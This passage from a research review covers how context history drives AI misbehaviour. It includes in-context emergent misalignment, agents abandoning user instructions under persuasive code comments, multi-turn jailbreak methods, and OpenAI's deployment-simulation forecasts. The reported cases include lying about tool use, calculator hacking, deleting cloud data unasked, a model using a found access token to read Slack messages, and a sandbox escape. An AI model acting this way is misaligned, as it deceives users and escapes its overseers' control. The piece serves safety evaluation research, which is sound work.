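An even shorter history can cause broader misbehaviour. Earlier research found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) tested whether bad examples in the context can have the same effect without any change to the model's weights. They placed 16 questions with harmful answers from a single field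 (medicine, finance or extreme sports) before a harmless question from outside that field, and had GPT-4o judge the reply.

Without the examples, the 11 models gave essentially no misaligned answers. With them, Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 21% of the time. The rate was 10% to 13% for the three other Gemini models, about 6% for the two Grok models, and less than 2% for the Kimi and Qwen models. After 16 common but harmless misconceptions, such as the belief that the colour red angers bulls, Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 24%, and some misaligned answers appeared after only two. Even 64 examples of insecure code had no effect on any of the four models that received them. Rates rose as the number of examples increased from two to 32, but only when the examples were of a kind the model would generalise from.

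Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between safety training and a tendency to continue whatever pattern the context contains. In one case, a user who wanted to dive without training asked what could go wrong. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that a safety warning would break the pattern of incorrect answers, and replied, "Nothing bad will happen." Adding an instruction to put safety first cut Gemini's rate of such answers from 24% to 1%, while an instruction to follow the context raised it to 41%.

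A less worrying explanation is that the model was responding to an apparent request. All the examples sat in a single user message that ended with an empty slot for the next response, which a model could reasonably interpret as a request for one more wrong answer. But an agent that fetches documents can end up with a page of bad advice in its context when no user has asked for more, and it is unclear how well the result transfers to that case.

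### Pressure against an instruction

The arguments and examples in these experiments push the model in a particular direction, and a longer history often contains more of them. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of this pressure from the effect of time. Earlier work on goal drift had used simulations such as stock trading. In this study, a coding agent received 12 requests in random order, along with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. One instruction told the agent not to anonymise user records, because another team had authority to use the full data.

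In half the conditions, the code also contained comments that argued against the instruction. The milder ones read like tips from a colleague, and the strongest read like a legal notice. The researchers ran every condition ten times on each of three models: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

The comments had large effects. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction about unanonymised records when no one objected to it, but broke it almost every time when there were objections in the comments. In another condition, GPT-5 mini was told to prioritise speed over repeated security checks. It obeyed at the first request, but by the ninth it was breaking the instruction in all ten runs.

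The models drifted little in the reverse experiments, where the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed or convenience. Most drift was towards security and privacy, values that the models presumably acquired in training. The exception was Grok Code Fast 1, which exported personal data in response to comments, although it had been told to anonymise the data.

Even a drift towards privacy can be a security risk, because the agent has set aside what its user told it on the basis of unsigned text in a file, and anyone who can edit the file can write such text. Saebo and colleagues point out that an attacker could invent a security concern to stop an agent from following a legitimate order.

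GPT-5 mini's climb from no violations to 100% could be due to length or to pressure, because each step also added persuasive comments to the context. The runs without comments are a better test of length, and in most of them the violation rate stayed flat. In one run without comments, where agents were told to write passwords into the code for convenience, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke the instruction more often over time. A second check, which looked only for deliberate violations, did not confirm these violations, so the models may have just lost track of the instruction. The researchers conclude that the number of steps matters much less consistently than pressure does. They also acknowledge that the codebases were small and the choices somewhat contrived.

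### Order and pace

A history's effect can also change when its length and content stay the same. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied conversations of up to seven turns in which a second model, working from a professional role, leads the target towards material it should refuse. Their framework, STAR, succeeded in 74% to 96% of attempts against five models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. All five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The method also edits the stored history, which a user of an ordinary chat service cannot do.

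The more lasting contribution is a set of tests in which the researchers kept the last message fixed and changed what came before it. Shuffling the earlier scenes, without removing any, made the target substantially less likely to comply. Shortening the history also reduced compliance, but not steadily, since the last scene alone produced more compliance than the last two together. Adding a refusal to the history reduced compliance wherever it was placed, and most of all when it came late or replaced the opening. This fits the tendency to continue patterns that Afonin and colleagues describe, because an earlier refusal is also an example for the model to follow.

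Li, Zhang and colleagues also measured Llama 3 8B's internal activity along a direction that earlier research had found to track refusal. Higher values go with refusing. At the final layer, the value was 2.35 for the blunt request, 0.13 after the first turn of the conversation, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third. The researchers stress that the decline is continuous, but about 94% of it came with the first turn, which introduced the role and a softer wording.

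Another of their tests supports this emphasis on the opening. Removing the accumulated history lowered the success rate on Llama 3 8B by 25.5%, more than removing any other component did. But the full method had succeeded in 94% of attempts on that benchmark, so roughly 70% still succeeded with no history. A low value on the refusal direction is not in itself a sign of trouble, because innocent technical discussions and creative writing also have low values.

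*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that safety kept declining in automated adversarial conversations run to a depth of 101, but cautions that accumulated context may not be the only cause. Even these much longer attacks therefore don't settle whether behaviour changes with the length of a history or with its content.

Other researchers have found signs that gradual change does no harm, or even helps. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, borrowed survival analysis, the statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Its central quantity is the hazard, the probability of failing in a given round among the conversations that have not failed yet. If h(t) is the hazard in round t, the share of conversations that survive past that round is

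S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Suppose that 10 of 100 conversations fail in the first round, a hazard of 10%. If 18 of the remaining 90 fail in the second round, the hazard has risen to 20%, and 72 of the original 100 conversations survive. Repeated chances to fail can't by themselves explain this rise in the hazard.

The data covered 36,951 turns from conversations with nine models, several of them now old. Each conversation began with an exam-style question that the model had answered correctly. Up to eight follow-ups then pushed it to change its answer, for example by appealing to emotion or to expert opinion. The first wrong answer counted as failure. The researchers measured how much each user message differed in meaning from the one before it and kept a running total of these differences.

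A large change between two consecutive messages sharply raised the hazard of failure, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. A large running total of these changes appeared to protect against failure, lengthening the expected time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. The researchers suggest that models adapt to a conversation that changes gradually.

The first result is plausible, at least for eight rounds of pressure on factual questions. The second can be explained without assuming that the model adapts. A conversation can reach a high total only by surviving the earlier jumps, and the ones that survive are probably those in which the model held its answer firmly from the start. Another of the paper's results also counts against the idea that cumulative drift is protective. The quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift had a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with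 nearly eight or more for the low-risk group.

The hazard estimates may still be useful as a warning, whatever explains them. In a retrospective test on 140 conversations, a monitor built on them raised an alert before the wrong answer in 76% of the conversations that failed and a false alarm in 19% of the others.

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, go further and offer a formula for the moment when a model's output turns from good to bad. The two physicists, from George Washington University, represent a typical desirable answer by a vector B, a typical undesirable one by D, and each piece of the conversation so far by a vector Pᵢ. The dot product of two vectors, such as B·D, measures how strongly they align. The number of desirable outputs before the first undesirable one is then approximately

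n* = Σᵢ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) exp(Pᵢ·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B/T)]

rounded up to a whole number, where T is a constant that depends on the model's attention mechanism. The top line is the lead that the conversation gives to the good answer. The bottom line is how much of that lead each further good output uses up, which happens when the good answer happens to lie close to the bad one in the model's internal space. The exponentials give more weight to pieces that attract more attention. With a weighted lead of 10 and a loss of 3 per output, the model tips after four. A negative top line means that it tips at once. If the top line is positive and the bottom line negative, it can stay good indefinitely.

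On this account, the content of a history fixes the model's tendency, and length does harm only by giving that tendency time to take effect. A long history on one subject may therefore be safe and a short one on another unsafe. The evidence is thin so far. Johnson and Huo tested six models with between 124 million and 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The formula correctly predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed in 16 of 18 cases, or 15 of 16 when two borderline cases are excluded. Always predicting immediate tipping would have been right in 13 of the 18.

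The journal version appeared in October 2026 and covers seven small models. Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* reports that the formula was right in 19 of 21 cases in that version, and that it works less well when several answers compete or when the meaning depends on a word like "not". *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) extends it to Pythia-12B, which has 12 billion parameters but is still far from a current commercial model with safety training. Outsiders cannot see the internal vectors of such a commercial model.

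The order of questions also mattered in these small models. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* describes a test in which GPT-2's answers about vaccines and self-harm were good when the question "Are vaccines bad?" came first and worrying when it came last. The explicit formula can reflect this only in part, because it adds up the pieces of the conversation without regard to their order. Shuffling a fixed history would therefore leave n* unchanged, but it made a substantial difference in the STAR tests. Wei Xing, a lecturer in AI at the University of Sheffield, compared the approach to explaining a whole car by studying one spark plug when he spoke to Live Science.

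### Varying one thing at a time

Making a history longer usually changes several other things about it. Evaluators need to vary at least five features separately: the history's length, its topic, who wrote each part, where the important parts appear, and whether anything in it encourages the behaviour under test. The experiments include workable methods for most of these. Evaluators can compare conversations on different topics at equal token counts, move the same warning or instruction from the beginning of a history to the end, and run every history with and without the persuasive passages.

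We learn least from these experiments about how behaviour depends on who wrote the history. Afonin and colleagues put all their bad examples in the user's message and acknowledge that the results might differ if the examples were in the model's own earlier turns. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used only the models' own replies. A direct test would present the same bad advice as a user's text, as a retrieved document and as something the model had said. The question is especially important for long runs, because an agent that has worked for hours has written much of its own history.

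*DelusionEval* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to delusional users, accounts for the chatbot's own earlier behaviour. The researchers add a set number of earlier messages before a short stretch of conversation, keeping only the cases where that many messages existed. They then fit a statistical model with two variables, the depth of the context and how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour. If the earlier behaviour explains the result and the depth doesn't, the chatbot is repeating itself, and a short history with the same lapses should produce the same behaviour.

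Five features with two settings each make 32 histories, so running each one 100 times takes 3,200 runs per question. A well-chosen half of the histories is enough to estimate the effect of every feature and every pair of features, provided that combinations of three or more matter little. The pairs are worth estimating because the effect of one feature can depend on another. In the coding experiments, extra steps did most of their damage when someone was arguing against the instruction, and in the padding experiments the same number of tokens did more damage after the task than before it. A test that varied only length, with friendly material placed before the task, could have missed both effects.

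## How can evaluators sample the histories a model will really meet?

Experiments that vary one feature of a history at a time can show which features matter, but not how often each kind of history occurs. People rarely, if ever, send ChatGPT 200,000 random tokens or interview it for a hundred rounds about life as a vampire. A developer that already serves a similar model has logs of real conversations, with long and short ones in their actual proportions. These logs also include the typos, changes of subject and vague requests that a test writer would probably leave out.

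In June 2026 OpenAI published a method, called deployment simulation, for testing new models on these logs. It takes a real conversation up to one of the user's messages, discards the old model's reply, and has the new model write another. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and check it against several releases in the GPT-5 series.

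### From old conversations to a forecast

To test a candidate model before release, the researchers draw user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic with the model already in use. For each message, they keep the prefix, which is the conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest. This weights each conversation by its number of user messages, so one with forty has forty chances of selection. The rule seems to have changed since. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which applies the method to a later model, describes drawing conversations uniformly and regenerating only the last reply. A conversation of forty messages then gets no more weight than a single question, which makes the sample less useful for studying long histories.

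X then writes one response to each prefix, in a set-up as close to the live product as the researchers can make it. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list, and they add any important ones. For each item on the list, they write instructions for a grader, another model that labels responses. They freeze these instructions so that a later difference in rates can't come from a change in the grading. The share of responses the grader flags is the forecast.

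Write D_Y for the distribution of prefixes h from Y's deployment. The forecast for misbehaviour c is

r(X → Y) = average, over h drawn from D_Y, of P(X shows c | h)

The arrow points from the model that writes the response to the model whose traffic supplied the prefix, so 5.4 → 5.2 means GPT-5.4 responds to prefixes from conversations people had with GPT-5.2.

After release, the researchers run the same graders on X's real traffic. They check whether the audit missed any important new misbehaviour, whether each known kind became more or less common in line with the forecast, and how close the forecast rates were to the real ones. Few safety tests can be checked this way. For example, a score of 94% on deliberately difficult prompts doesn't imply any particular failure rate in ordinary use, so what happens after release can't show it to be wrong.

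### How well the forecasts did

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. They finalised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but made those for the earlier models in retrospect.

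They compared the simulation with two forecasting methods that need fewer resources. One uses Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI reports on in its system cards. The other assumes that each rate will be the same as it was for the previous model.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and Challenging Prompts also gave scores, the simulation got the direction right 12 times (92%) and Challenging Prompts 7 times (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the test could not indicate any direction. For smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance. The simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9.

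The forecast rates were usually roughly right. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. The results for GPT-5.4 varied a good deal between categories, as these examples show (all rates are per 100,000 replies).

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
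|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best on the first row. Lying about tools became three times as common, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. It did worst on the last row, calculator hacking, which means using the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. That forecast was 21 times too low. Anyone who compared it with GPT-5.2's real rate would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but it tripled.

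Over all 20 categories, the simulation did no better than assuming that nothing would change. It was closer in 11 of them but not on average. For the average, Williams and colleagues used a standard score for probability forecasts. If the grader flags K of N replies and the forecast rate was p, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and a lower score is better. Common behaviours dominate this score. The loss on fabricated facts was larger than the simulation's whole deficit, so without that one category the simulation would have come out ahead, and without its success on lying about tools it would have been far behind. A test that depends this much on two categories can't really separate the two methods.

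Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is less impressive than it sounds. The categories are defined by how much their rates changed, so an evaluator can't identify them before release. Selecting them also puts the no-change assumption at a disadvantage, because it is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every one. In the nine categories that changed less, the simulation was more accurate in only three.

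The simulation did better against Challenging Prompts, predicting rates more closely in 6 of 9 categories, but this result is not a clean test either. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released, but these did not significantly beat either rival method. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before they had seen the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the comparison data, both of which had favoured their method. They say the final result is not confirmatory.

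The audit for new misbehaviour has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an audit of that model's simulated deployment would have caught it before release. It was also the most common misaligned behaviour in the data, so this result is weak evidence of how well the audit would detect rarer ones. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

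### Where the calculator-hacking error came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the live product, or because people's conversations with the old model differ from those they will have with the new one. Williams and colleagues separated these by running a third set of replays after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own traffic (5.4 → 5.4). The total error is then a product of two ratios:

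r(5.4 → 5.2) / real rate = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / real rate] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)]

The first ratio on the right holds the model and the source of the histories fixed, so any difference comes from the environment. The second holds the model and the environment fixed, so any difference comes from the prefixes. If one ratio is above 1 and the other is below 1, the two errors partly cancel, and the forecast can look good despite both.

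For calculator hacking, the left side is 1.7 / 35.2, or about 1/21. Williams and colleagues report that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Different prefixes therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5, and the environment must explain the remaining factor of at least 8. This implies that even when GPT-5.4 replied to its own users' conversations in the simulation, it showed calculator hacking in at most about 4 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 35 in the live product.

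Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies through a different software pipeline from the one that serves users. They have since fixed this. Browser misuse is also a behaviour that a simulation could easily get wrong when its browser differs slightly from the real one.

Using conversations with GPT-5.2 in place of conversations with GPT-5.4 added an error of at most a factor of 2.5 in any of the 20 categories, which is encouraging for sampled histories. The estimate is rough for rare behaviours, though, because a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 amounts to only about three cases in roughly 200,000 conversations.

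If the environment distorts the results for both models in the same way, an evaluator can correct for it by simulating the old model too. For harassment, the simulation gave GPT-5.2 a rate of 37.6 when its real rate was 56.0, so it seems to miss about a third of the cases. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by the same proportion gives about 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. For sexual content, however, the correction would have made the forecast worse, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the real rate was 110.

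For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, OpenAI compared simulations of the new model and GPT-5.5 to forecast changes, rather than relying on the raw rates. It predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content, roughly 40% fewer bad responses on mental health, and about 30% fewer false claims to have completed a task. The median environment error had fallen to 1.2-fold for disallowed content and was 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation so much that the real rates were no longer comparable with them. Running the old and new versions of the simulation side by side for one release would have let OpenAI check how well those forecasts predicted the real rates.

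The age of the sample also matters. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than they changed overall from one model to the next. Updates to the instructions that OpenAI gives the model may explain some of this variation, but Williams and colleagues think they should have drawn their prefixes from the most recent traffic instead of a long period.

### Simulating the tools of an agent

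A chat reply needs little from the outside world, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls to answer one request, and each call depends on the state of files, services and network connections at the time. Evaluators often cannot rebuild all of this, and running an untested model on the live systems would risk the damage they want to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools. When the candidate runs a command, the simulator writes what the command would have returned. They gave the simulator the original run, so that it can return the same result for an identical command. It also has a database of past tool calls and their results, read-only access to network services, and a copy of the code as it stood at the time, where it can run commands that need no network. The original run also helps the simulator reproduce failures, such as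 a service that was down. Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often bring out misaligned behaviour, so a simulator whose tools always worked would make the candidate look better than it is.

They tried this on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by OpenAI staff. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 was the candidate. To measure realism, they showed a judge built on GPT-5.4 the shared history followed by two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. If the imitation were perfect, the judge would choose the simulated ending 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it.

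A score of 49.5% shows only that this judge could not tell simulated tool results from real ones. A made-up test result that looks plausible would pass, even if the real test would have failed and led the agent to act differently. The judge was also the same model as the simulator, so it might share the simulator's blind spots. In later work with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it chose the simulated ending as the real one 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, so the newer judge identified the real ending in about 58% of pairs. A different model often wrote the real ending, so the judge may have recognised the model's style rather than a flaw in the simulated tools.

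Comparing misbehaviour rates in simulated and real use is a more direct check. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 redid its own Codex work with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour were only just within the margin of error of those in the real work. The same kind of simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored the model's real use inside the company.

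OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of the Astra runs and 73 of the Sol runs. In one Astra run, a user had asked why notifications were arriving twice. The model looked through a running service's settings, found its secret access token, and used the token to read Slack messages as if it were the service. Astra had fewer flagged runs overall, but it searched for credentials more often than Sol. It also remarked more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

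### Whose conversations are in the sample

The 1.3 million conversations cover only part of what people do with OpenAI's models. They come only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, OpenAI's own employees, Codex, and all use through the API, the interface that other companies build their products on. For technical reasons, they dropped every conversation with an attached file.

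Several of these exclusions probably remove long histories in particular. A conversation about an attached contract can begin with tens of thousands of tokens, and much of the work that agents do for other companies goes through the API. People who opt out of data sharing or choose a temporary chat may also be discussing more sensitive matters than other users. Nobody can tell from the remaining data how much including these conversations would change the rates.

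The Codex samples include only tasks whose files OpenAI could restore, so they are less likely to include runs that changed a live database or depended on a service that has since changed. OpenAI treats the results as evidence about use inside the company and cautions against applying them directly to customers.

Before the tests, software strips out account identifiers and anything else that could identify a person. This protects users, but it may also remove part of what makes a long history distinctive, such as names and personal details that a user has mentioned over many sessions. Outsiders also can't rerun the tests, because OpenAI protects privacy by publishing only totals and comparisons.

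To find out what outsiders could do without the logs, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a set of one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users had agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers took 100,000 of the conversations and had three recent models rewrite the last reply. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in about 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

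That is surprisingly good for conversations that are two or three years old and were held with much weaker models. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts about as often as in real use. Nothing in the old conversations could have led it to do so, so some misbehaviour evidently depends very little on the history.

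The method works less well for the behaviour most relevant to long runs. Sheahan and Carroll singled out six categories that seem most connected with agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work, and found errors about 37 times larger there than elsewhere. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold they report for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, but the method also did significantly worse on the agent categories by a second measure. Outsiders also can't see a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to judge dishonesty. Hiding the reasoning raised the average misalignment error only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

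Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of those models also appeared in a ranking made with Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial multi-turn audits, and for these the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may pick up a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common, minor failings. I think the second explanation should be ruled out before anyone treats a ranking from short chats as evidence about dangerous behaviour.

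In Sheahan and Carroll's WildChat sample, about 67% of conversations had two user messages or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Evaluators can use such data to test how a model behaves near the start of a conversation, but they can learn little from it about the fortieth turn. Sheahan and Carroll call for public collections of long conversations with tool use across several sessions, which developers could check against their private data.

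### Another model's history

Even in perfect logs, the old model wrote every earlier reply, so the new model answers only once, at the end of a conversation it might have steered elsewhere. Histories like these are off-policy, meaning that another model, a person or a script produced them. If the new model flatters its users more than the old one did, then after twenty turns they may ask questions that appear in no sample of old conversations.

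The size of the resulting error depends on how far the two sets of histories differ and on how the candidate behaves where they do:

real rate − forecast = Σ over h of [D_X(h) − D_Y(h)] × P(X shows c | h)

Assuming a perfect environment, the error is zero if the two models lead to the same histories, or if the candidate behaves the same way in all of them. Otherwise, it can be as large as the total variation distance between the two distributions of histories. This is a weak guarantee for rare behaviour, because even at a distance of 1% the forecast could be off by 1,000 in 100,000, while the real rates in the table above range from 11 to about 322 in 100,000.

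Errors of this kind build up when one lapse makes the next more likely. Suppose a candidate has a one in a thousand chance, at each reply, of going along with a user's delusion for the first time. After that, it does so in 30% of its replies. Over forty replies, it will give about 0.27 bad replies on average. If the prefixes come from an older model that never slipped, the simulation captures only first lapses and predicts 0.04, about a seventh of the true figure.

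Off-policy histories can also make a candidate look worse than it is. After ten turns of bad advice from the old model, a candidate that might never have started giving bad advice itself may continue the pattern, as Gemini 3 Pro did with the harmful examples in its context.

Williams and colleagues recognise the problem and call their method a single-turn approximation. They report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates in preliminary experiments. The decomposition supports them. If GPT-5.4's own earlier replies had made it much more likely to misbehave, the replays on its own traffic would have produced far higher rates than the replays on GPT-5.2's, but the two rates never differed by more than about 2.5-fold. For ordinary chats with successive models from one company, using the old model's histories seems a tolerable shortcut.

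I would not extend that conclusion to long agent runs. The preliminary experiments were reported without figures or details of their length, and an improvement would have been hard to see when the environment alone could cause an eightfold error. Simulating more turns of a chat also requires a model to play the user, and a poor imitation could cancel out any gain from the extra turns. OpenAI itself says that simulating more than one response may become important to make the simulation more faithful.

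The results also average over conversations of every length. Williams and colleagues give no separate figures for long conversations, so a large error at turn 80 could be hidden by many short ones. They could easily fix this with their existing data by grouping the prefixes by length and reporting the forecast, the real rate and both parts of the error for each group.

The problem is harder when a model keeps notes between sessions, because after a month it will be working from notes it wrote itself. A prefix from last month's traffic contains the old model's notes or none at all, and regenerating one reply doesn't supply the candidate's own. The evaluator would have to replay each user's sessions in order and let the candidate build up its own memory, which means simulating weeks of use per user.

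New abilities are the hardest case because they lead to situations the old model could not have reached. OpenAI's long-running research model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, where earlier models had given up. The earlier models' logs would contain no history in which an agent is most of the way out, so evaluators could not use them to test what the new model does from that point. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence of robustness to a step change in what models can do.

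Where the evaluator cuts the history makes a large difference. In Codex, a single turn covers everything the agent does between the user's message and its final answer, which can be hundreds of tool calls. If the evaluator cuts at the user's first message and regenerates the whole run, the candidate model creates its own history and can get as far as its abilities allow. But as it departs further from the original run, the simulator can rely less on that run, so the tool results become less reliable as the histories become more realistic. If the evaluator cuts late, most of the tool results in the history are real, but another model made the decisions that led to them. Evaluators could measure the effect of this choice by replaying the same tasks from both cuts.

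As a partial remedy, OpenAI drew some of the prefixes for its internal simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol from staff use of a pre-final version of the same model. These histories are much closer to what the finished model would produce, and they can include situations that only a model of its ability gets into. The drawback is that someone has to use the model before the test is complete, so the earliest users need close monitoring to protect them.

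Another remedy is to have an artificial user talk to the candidate model from the start. OpenAI does this for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Each conversation develops in response to the model's replies, and OpenAI grades every reply instead of just the last. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on fixed self-harm prompts (94.5% against 91.7%) but slightly lower in the developing conversations (85.6% against 86.8%). The two tests use different cases, and the artificial users are deliberately difficult, so the reversal may not depend on who wrote the history. To find out, OpenAI could stop each of these conversations halfway, give the same history to both models, and compare their next replies.

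## What does a model do when it starts in the middle of a run that has gone wrong?

Researchers can also give several models the same half-finished history to see how they respond to misconduct that is already under way. In a continuation evaluation, researchers produce a run that has gone wrong, such as one in which an agent has begun to falsify experimental results. They cut the run and place everything before the cut in the context of the model under test, usually as if that model had done the work itself. The files have to match this history, because an agent that can't find the changes it supposedly made may stop to investigate. The researchers then let the model carry on and score what it does.

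The model may continue the misconduct, repair the damage or report it to the user. It may also do none of these and finish the task using the false results, which is easy to miss when scoring.

How often a model recovers matters as much as how often it first goes wrong. Suppose that an agent that is behaving well goes wrong with probability a at each step, and that an agent that has gone wrong returns to good behaviour with probability r. Over a long run, the share of steps it spends misbehaving approaches

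a / (a + r)

If a is one in a thousand and r is one half, the share is about 0.2%. If r is only one in fifty, the share is nearly 5%. Tests that start from a clean history can estimate a but give little information about r, because the agent has to go wrong before it can recover.

### Taking over a badly run fund

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put a model in charge of a simulated investment fund. Its standing instructions gave it a goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in as low as possible. Each step was one quarter of trading. The profitable stocks and the low-emission stocks were separate groups, so the model could serve one goal only at the expense of the other. The model also received emails and news articles that contained arguments for the rival goal but no orders to switch.

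The goal drift score compares each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure. If the model put 80% of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its score was 0.2. All four models tested, which are now old, drifted to some degree. With instructions that only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. More emphatic instructions greatly reduced drift. With them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, even in the hardest version of the test.

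In that version, the model first had to pursue the rival goal as a means to its real one, then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the first phase. The models were generally worse at selling the stocks they had bought in that phase than at buying the right ones afterwards.

Arike and colleagues tested whether the length of the temporary phase or its content caused the drift. When they replaced the whole phase with one token repeated to the same length, drift was much lower in nearly every case. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the model's own replies and tool calls with random strings, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the result suggestive. A model in this position may keep producing nonsense simply because its earlier turns contain nothing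 else.

They also swapped histories between their most and least reliable models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs that involved switching goals, but it bought some when it continued from GPT-4o mini's history. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude's. These differences were usually not significant either.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the exchange with newer models and a simpler score. Let S be the amount the fund has in stocks that serve its assigned goal, M the amount in stocks that serve the rival goal, and B the total budget. Then at each step

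drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / B

A fund with $7 million of its $10 million in the right stocks and $3 million in the wrong ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. When the fund has invested everything, the score is the share in the wrong stocks. Cash counts as half wrong, so a fund that held only cash would score 0.5. Because the score depends on current holdings, a model that has bought the wrong stocks can get back to zero by replacing them with the right ones.

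Every tested model newer than GPT-4o-mini showed essentially zero drift over 30 steps when it was told to maximise profit and pressed to invest in clean companies instead. The newer models then took over a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and continued it for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before acting usually recognised the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal.

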